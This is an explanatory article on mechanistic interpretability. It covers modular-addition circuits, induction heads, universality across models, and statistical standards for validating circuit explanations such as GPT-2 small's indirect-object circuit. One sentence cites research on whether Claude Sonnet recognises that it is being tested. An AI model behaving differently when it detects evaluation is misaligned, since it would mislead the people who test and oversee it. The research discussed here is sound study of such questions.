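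The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which are easy for feed-forward layers. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to be the same for every input:

| Measure | Pizza predicts | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's sensitivity to a and to b (1 = identical) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
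| How little the correct answer's score depends on a − b (0 to 1) | a low value | 0.17 | 0.85 |

When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. As they varied the network's width and attention strength, the learned method switched sharply between the Clock and the Pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used neither method. On this evidence, the claim that "transformers do modular addition with the Clock" was false even for networks closely similar to the one Nanda and colleagues had studied.

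### A common form for modular addition

Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. On the 12-hour clock, the answer to 8 + 6 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, which makes it 2, 6 or 10, so the answer is 2, the only number in both lists.

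A prime like 59 has no smaller factors, so the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron is active for a range of answers that lie close together on its circle. Neurons with other circles are active for other ranges, and the correct answer is where these ranges overlap. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and for prime and composite numbers. In many of these networks, they could replace the neurons with idealised waves without losing accuracy. They also predicted that the number of circles would grow only with the logarithm of the problem size, and experiments confirmed this.

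Under this account, the Clock and the Pizza could be two ways to carry out one general plan. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples and found that the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc in both, as the Pizza predicts, rather than the circle predicted by the Clock. They also prove that, under certain symmetry conditions on what the neurons learn, the shape must be either a disc or a torus (the surface of a ring), and report that hundreds of trained networks meet these conditions.

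They conclude that Zhong and colleagues' networks are no longer a counterexample to universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits. This is probably true of the first layer. But most of their evidence concerns the shape of the activations, and two networks could store numbers in the same shape and use them differently. The two published networks did score differently on the measures in the table above, so some difference between them remains to be explained.

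How much the networks share also depends on how finely we describe them. The description "several circles each narrow down the answer" fits all of them, but "the network averages two points on a circle" doesn't fit networks that receive the two numbers side by side, which learn the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place these networks in the same family as the others because flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc. The broader description applies to more networks but rules out fewer experimental results in any one of them.

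It is also unclear how far the common form extends beyond addition. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that it covers other groups, and they see the coset account of networks that combine rearrangements as support, but they did not test the groups in between. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to modular multiplication. If one writes each nonzero number as a power of the same base, multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5.

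### Induction heads in many models

The best-known general finding about language models is probably that many of them have induction heads, attention heads that continue A B C A B with C. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They identified induction heads in large models by this copying behaviour on repeated random text, so the finding that many models have them is partly about behaviour. The detailed account of how two heads work together to produce it comes from small models.

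"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also proposes a bolder hypothesis, that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. It measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no abrupt improvement.

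That exception supports the account. An induction head needs information about the previous token, which normally comes from a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let a head match on the previous token directly. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. It rates its evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as correlational for large models, where it has no ablations.

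In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later compared the effects of ablating induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output represents the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. The two sets hardly overlap, but heads that score high as one type tend to score fairly high as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt removed each type while keeping the top heads of the other.

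Yin and Steinhardt found that the relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads depended on what they measured. Function-vector heads mattered much more for learning a task from ten examples, though the two types had similar effects in the smallest model. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage to this kind of learning as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens, at least in models with more than 345 million parameters. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong versions of universality.

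*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division of labour in three more models. But two of them, one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers, relied more on induction heads than the standard model did. So the claim that language models contain induction heads has held up well, but what the heads appear to be for varies with the measure, model size and architecture.

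A theorem about induction heads covers much less. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and find that only three of these account for the emergence of an induction head. The theorem holds without exception for the minimal task and modified transformer they study, but it does not cover other tasks or networks.

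### What survives retraining

Even two copies of one architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, can differ internally. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 variants of small GPT-style models, most of them 50 times. They matched each attention head with the head in the same layer of another copy that attended to the most similar positions. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were consistently the least stable, and similarity fell as prompts got longer. The residual stream was more stable than the heads. A training method that keeps weights small made the heads more stable.

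A claim about one head in a middle layer may fail in a separately trained copy of the same model. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, suggests looking for what the copies share instead. His method finds directions in activation space that are active and influence the output. He calls them a core if the network can do the task with only those directions and fails without them.

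He first trained three transformers to predict a sequence in which each of four symbols depends only on the one before. Their weights were almost unrelated, and their cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But each core had three dimensions, and the three cores carried almost exactly the same information. A network that solves the task has to distinguish four symbols, and the points for four symbols span at most three dimensions around their average, so the task itself may have made the cores alike, whatever steps the networks use.

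In networks trained on addition modulo 53, every core contained rotations, but the networks differed in which rotations they used and how many. With longer training, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 as the networks added redundant copies of the same computation.

Schiffman also studied six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each, a single direction in a late layer controlled whether the model wrote singular or plural verbs. Reversing it after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. The finding is useful for controlling the models, but it does not show that they compute the verb's number in the same way, since they all have to produce that result shortly before writing the verb.

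The evidence from the task of choosing between two names is a little more detailed, since it links two steps. In all six models, Schiffman found one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence. A linear map fitted to predict the second core from the first in one model accounted for an average of 60% of the change in another model's second core after a swap at its first, compared with 77% for that other model's own map.

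### Equivalence without an explanation

On the same task, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* reports the opposite result for a different set of models. Its test for a shared interpretation gave an average similarity of only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models.

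The findings don't directly contradict each other, because none of Schiffman's six models is a Pythia model, and two networks can pass similar information between the same two places by different steps. But it is too early to say that language models in general share a mechanism for this task.

If the method is reliable, it could save a lot of work within a model family. It rated Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B as equivalent, so an explanation of the smaller model might also apply to the larger one, which is almost 20 times its size. Researchers would still need to test the explanation on the larger model, especially since the method also found some unexplained similarity between particular GPT-2 and Pythia models.

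### Generality with exceptions

The general claims from this work are more like those of biology than those of mathematics. Biologists still say that mammals give birth to live young and record the egg-laying platypus as an exception, whereas a single counterexample would refute a theorem. "Language models have induction heads" is likewise a generalisation from the models that researchers have examined, but the claim that a left-to-right transformer can't use later tokens holds for every such model, including those nobody has built.

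A claim that extends to other networks is stronger when its exceptions can be explained. Olsson and colleagues explained why one-layer models lack induction heads, and changed the architecture to test that explanation. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why GPT-2 and Pythia would choose between two names differently.

The number of models tested also limits the conclusion. If a finding held in 12 out of 12 randomly chosen models, the true rate of exceptions could still plausibly be as high as 22%, and for 6 out of 6 it could be 39%. Real samples provide weaker evidence because researchers choose public, convenient models, many of which are closely related. Of Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, seven are Pythia models, four are GPT-2 models and one is Llama 2. If models in the same family nearly always agree, this sample is closer to three cases than to twelve, and a finding that holds in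 three out of three families could still have exceptions in more than half of all families.

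## When an explanation counts as validated

Researchers have not agreed on when a mechanistic hypothesis counts as validated. The main proposals are easiest to compare on a single case, the circuit that GPT-2 small supposedly uses to choose between two names. GPT-2 small is an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They built sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.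 The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

According to their hypothesis, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Three groups of attention heads do most of the work:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this record and steer later heads away from "John".
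3. Name mover heads, also at the end, therefore attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

Four other groups bring the total to 26 heads. Previous token heads and induction heads give the model another way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers lower the score of the right name, possibly to prevent overconfident predictions. Backup name movers take over when the ordinary name movers are ablated, which is why ablating all the ordinary ones at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

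Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced the signal each head sends to a later component with the one it sends on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They also tested what particular heads do, for example by calculating what a name mover would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They did not explain the feed-forward layers, although the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

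### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. To ablate a head, they replaced its activation with its average over sentences that have the same template but three different names. The average preserves the grammar and removes any sign of which name appears twice. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit with everything else ablated.

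- **Faithfulness:** the circuit does the task about as well as the model, so F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** for every set K of heads in the circuit, ablating K leaves the circuit and the model with similar logit differences.
- **Minimality:** for every head in the circuit, there is some set K such that ablating the head as well as K makes a noticeable difference.

The sets are there to deal with backups. In the small network described earlier, two units both copy the input bit p, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only one of the units is perfectly faithful. But if we ablate that unit, the network still has a working copy of p and the circuit doesn't, so the circuit isn't complete. A circuit with both units is complete. It is also minimal, because each unit becomes essential once the other is removed.

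The indirect-object circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Every head also passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness was harder to establish. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, then whole groups of heads, and then searched for the subsets that produced the largest gaps between circuit and model. The random subsets and the groups gave small gaps, but the search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the circuit fails the most demanding tests.

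They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so by faithfulness alone it beats the full circuit. Tests that removed random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

All three criteria measure only which heads matter. An explanation that identified the right 26 heads but mixed up their roles would get exactly the same scores, even if it claimed that the name movers detect repetition and the duplicate token heads copy names.

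### The same circuit under other ablations

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit, which they describe as the most studied in any language model. They found that the 87% figure depends heavily on the method of ablation. An experimenter has to decide how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which values to substitute, and at which token positions. The experimenter also has to decide whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

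Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score rose substantially. With ablations at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which is the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Using activations from another sentence instead of averages also lowered it, although the difference was not statistically significant when connections were ablated. Sentences in which the repeated name comes first scored consistently higher than those in which it comes second.

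A circuit's score can even depend on whether we average over sentences before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so if we average first, the circuit recovers 100%. If we calculate the percentage for each sentence first, we get 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives substantially higher scores for their circuit.

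The same example shows that an average can hide large errors on single sentences. For the real circuit, the middle half of the sentence scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers are not very informative, since any sentence on which the model barely prefers one name will produce a huge percentage. The spread among ordinary sentences is more concerning, because it means the circuit often fails to match the model on a given sentence.

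Two ablations can give different circuits without either being a mistake. Miller and colleagues show this with a network, compiled with Tracr, that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions to an attention head. If we replace that connection's activation with one from another input, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every input. If we set it to zero, the network loses the positions and fails. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only when we ablate by setting activations to zero.

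An earlier benchmark had mixed the two. Its reference circuit included such connections, but the three search algorithms it tested replaced activations with ones from other inputs, or approximated doing so, and therefore seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues made the ablations match, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

When the model has to choose between two names, replacing activations with zeros also tests the mechanism that makes it expect a name at all. Replacing them with averages from the same template leaves that mechanism intact and tests only how the model picks between the names. Both are reasonable to study, but a faithfulness score means little until the researcher says which one it measures. Fixing a pass mark in advance doesn't help much either if the researcher can still choose the ablation afterwards.

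### Tests against a null hypothesis

Even once the ablation method is chosen, it isn't obvious whether 87% is good. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns this question into statistical tests. Each test rejects a null hypothesis if results at least this extreme would have less than a 5% chance of occurring under it.

Two of the six circuits tested came from networks compiled with Tracr. An induction circuit and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function came from small trained transformers. The last two, both in GPT-2 small, were the indirect-object circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

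In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit does better than the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs, as if chance decided which one wins.
- **Independence:** after someone ablates the circuit, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a useless one, in over 90% of comparisons. To get useless connections, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit.

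| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python variable names | fail | fail | unclear |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |

The entry is unclear because the main results list that circuit as minimal, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its connections pass.

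The indirect-object circuit did better than the model on 24% of inputs, the highest figure for any of the trained networks. But the equivalence test counts only how often the circuit scores higher, not by how much. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every sentence would fail, while one that scored far above it on half of the sentences and far below it on the rest would pass. The test also doesn't work for the compiled circuits, which always tie with their networks, so Shi and colleagues count them as passing because they are equivalent by design.

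Shi and colleagues' minimality test also conflicts with completeness. In the network with two copies of p, a complete circuit has to include both units. Zeroing either one changes nothing while the other still works, so the complete circuit fails their test, though it passes Wang and colleagues' version. The indirect-object circuit was built to include backup heads, so we should expect some of its connections to look unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, without much effect on faithfulness.

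Two more flexible tests have the null hypothesis that the circuit is no better than a random one. The first compares faithfulness, and all four circuits from trained networks did well on it. The two in GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the whole model's connections. The second test compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random one of the same size. Ablating each of the four did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. For three of them, it also did more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the whole network.

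In the damage test, however, ablating either circuit in GPT-2 small did more harm than ablating the entire model when the replacement activations came from altered sentences. Shi and colleagues conclude that this kind of damage isn't enough to judge a circuit by.

In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the property being tested, so a poor circuit can pass simply because the sample was too small to reject that hypothesis. In the flexible tests, a circuit passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected, so a small sample makes passing harder. The induction circuit's pass on independence is therefore weaker evidence than its success against random circuits, especially as Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often flawed circuits pass their strict tests.

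### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the untrained control described earlier into a statistical test. The researcher runs the whole interpretability method on B copies of the network with random weights. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). If two out of 100 copies score that well, the p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them does.

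Comparing probes with those on randomly initialised networks changes the result of some ordinary probing experiments. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

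The other layers may still contain the information. The words of a sentence reveal a lot about its parts of speech, and much of this survives a pass through random layers. Comparing trained layers with random ones separates what training added from what was already in the input. In Pythia-160M, for example, the starting vectors for place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the last trained layers did clearly better than random ones.

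A GPT-2 with random weights would be a poor baseline for the indirect-object circuit. It doesn't meaningfully favour either name, so there is nothing for a circuit to explain, and almost any circuit from the trained model would look good by comparison. Random circuits inside the trained model are harder to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists other options, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained network, and notes that each tests something different.

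### Checking every step

None of these comparisons tests whether the heads do what the explanation says. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a standard that does. It needs two translations for each step of the explanation, one that reads symbols off the network's activations and one that turns symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to meet four conditions, which they call axioms:

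| | Explanation does all the steps so far | Explanation does only the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Its intermediate result matches the network's | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence |
| The network, continuing from that result, gives its usual answer | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |

Testing the steps of an explanation one at a time isn't enough because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as 10%.

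Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer trained to solve a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a list of clauses such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", and the network has to output whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Each input has ten clauses and at most five variables, so there are at most 32 choices to check. The network was right 99.76% of the time.

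In the proposed explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons each respond to formulas that particular truth assignments satisfy, and the network answers yes if any of these neurons is active. Under the simpler of two descriptions, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The more detailed description uses decision trees, which can also capture assignments that make a neuron less active.

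The table gives upper limits on the error rates, at 95% confidence.

| Step | Intermediate result is wrong | Network's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing into clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, detailed version | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, simple version | 30.9% | 0.3% |

If we looked only at answers, we would choose the simple version, even though it is wrong about the neurons much more often. An explanation can be wrong about which neurons are active and still give the right answer, since one active neuron is enough for a yes. The neuron error rates are strict, because a single mistake among the 34 neurons counts as a failure.

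The replacement results relied on translating "active" back into an activation of 2, although Palumbo and colleagues had counted anything above 0.5 as active. Without that boost, the detailed version changed 25% of the network's answers and the simple version 13.5%. The answers evidently depend on how strongly the neurons fire, which neither version describes.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested the Clock explanation of modular addition. Its intermediate results are continuous numbers, so the test needs a rule for when two of them count as equal. When they treated two states as equal if they led to the same later results, the explanation matched the network on every test input. When they rounded to one decimal place, its second step never matched. The first, more lenient rule makes the check on intermediate results much closer to a check on outputs, and they acknowledge that this limits what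 the check can show.

Like the causal abstraction error described earlier, the axioms have an advantage over IIA because they compare intermediate results directly. Neither of these studies tried them on the indirect-object circuit, but Wang and colleagues checked one of its steps in a similar way. The duplicate token and induction heads supposedly pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. Changing the position in these heads' output had at least 88% of the effect of altering the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8%.

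### What a finite sample supports

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) addresses a more basic problem, which is that researchers usually report an average over a few thousand interventions without saying how far off it might be or what it is an average of.

A score has no definite meaning unless the researcher specifies which inputs and interventions it covers. Asiaee shows this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. He removed half of one layer's 512 units, keeping those whose activations varied most, and then swapped the remaining units' activations between images. The reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%.

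Once the researcher has named both, a standard bound gives the margin of error. Suppose every intervention gets a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher draws n of them at random, with n fixed beforehand. Except with probability δ, the average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and ln(2/0.05) is about 3.689. A margin of 0.01 therefore requires n = 3.689 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 interventions. A margin of 0.05 takes only 738. The 512 test pairs in the study of how Llama counts months give a margin of 0.06, so the IIA of 93.4% for the starting month could really be anything from about 87% to 99%.

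The bound doesn't hold if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because every check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks and whenever they stop. The simplest kind divides the 5% risk among all possible stopping points, and it needs about 139,000 interventions to bring the margin down to 0.01.

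A more efficient kind of interval uses imaginary bets. For every possible true value, the researcher starts with a stake of 1 and bets against that value as the scores come in. If the value is correct, the chance that the stake ever grows to 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out every value whose stake reaches 20, and the interval consists of the values that remain. The interval shrinks quickly when the scores don't vary much. In Asiaee's experiments, betting usually reduced the number of interventions needed to confirm a high score by a factor of 10 to 30.

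Several differences between methods turned out to have little support:

- A learned way of compressing the digit network beat removing units at random by 3.3 percentage points. The simple interval was ±6.7 points, so it included no difference at all. The betting interval was ±1.6 points, which does support a difference.
- Three ways to measure disagreement between networks gave overlapping intervals when each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped. At 50%, two of them clearly differed.
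- Five versions of the indirect-object circuit, with 3 to 13 heads, recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's behaviour. After 2,000 interventions the simple intervals were about ±7 points, far too wide to rank them. The betting intervals were about ±0.5 points, and those for 9, 11 and 13 heads still overlapped almost completely.

Two methods can differ in quality even if their confidence intervals overlap. Asiaee recommends testing both on the same inputs and interventions, which usually gives a more precise comparison. Researchers who pick the best of many candidates also need to correct for the number they tested. For example, dividing the 5% risk of error equally among GPT-2 small's 144 heads raises the number of interventions needed for a margin of error of 0.01 to about 43,300 per head.

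The recovery scores for the indirect-object circuit are much higher than Wang and colleagues' 87%, but they measure something easier. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted sentence and copied in the circuit's activations from a normal one. Three name movers were enough to recover 96.4%, because their activations on the normal sentence already contain the results of the earlier steps. This shows that the answer passes through those heads, but it doesn't show that they can work it out alone. He also set scores below 0% to 0% and scores above 100% to 100%, so a sentence on which the circuit overshoots counts as a perfect match. The interval gives a very precise estimate of this score, but Asiaee is clear that it doesn't show whether the score captures the mechanism. To show that, a researcher would still need stated assumptions of the kind that Lin and Liu propose.

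### Success on a measurable task

In 2025, some researchers argued that interpretability should be judged mainly by what people can do with it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's mechanistic interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that nobody can measure directly yet. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. It still welcomes exploratory work, but says this work should have a time limit and end with a check on a proxy task.

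In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested. In that work, simple steering (adding a vector to the model's activations) worked better than more complex methods.

Wang and colleagues had tried something like a proxy task for their circuit. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They gave it passages with an extra sentence about the other person, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one about the gift. The model rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the increase.

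This is a successful prediction about new inputs, and it didn't require a complete circuit. But Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these passages without the circuit, just by trying sentences. On the pragmatic view, the circuit would have to do better than that. Wang and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these passages. Their analysis doesn't cover this, so they don't fully understand why the prediction came true.

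Critics worry about how this standard would affect the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that take fewer resources and never look inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever scores best on the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses. These arguments concern which research to fund more than whether a given explanation is true.

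Joshi and colleagues' objection that success may not carry over is more relevant to validation, because a proxy task also tests only a sample of inputs. People who favour full reverse-engineering hope that a deeper explanation will hold up better when the inputs or the model change. That is plausible but not certain, because circuits also have a record of failing on variants of the task they came from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic outlook but recommends the same precautions, because a benchmark with no null comparison and no margin of error can also produce false discoveries.

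Success on a task also doesn't show which steps produced it. The passages that cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes are evidence that it relies on repetition, but they don't show which heads detect the repetition or what information those heads pass on.
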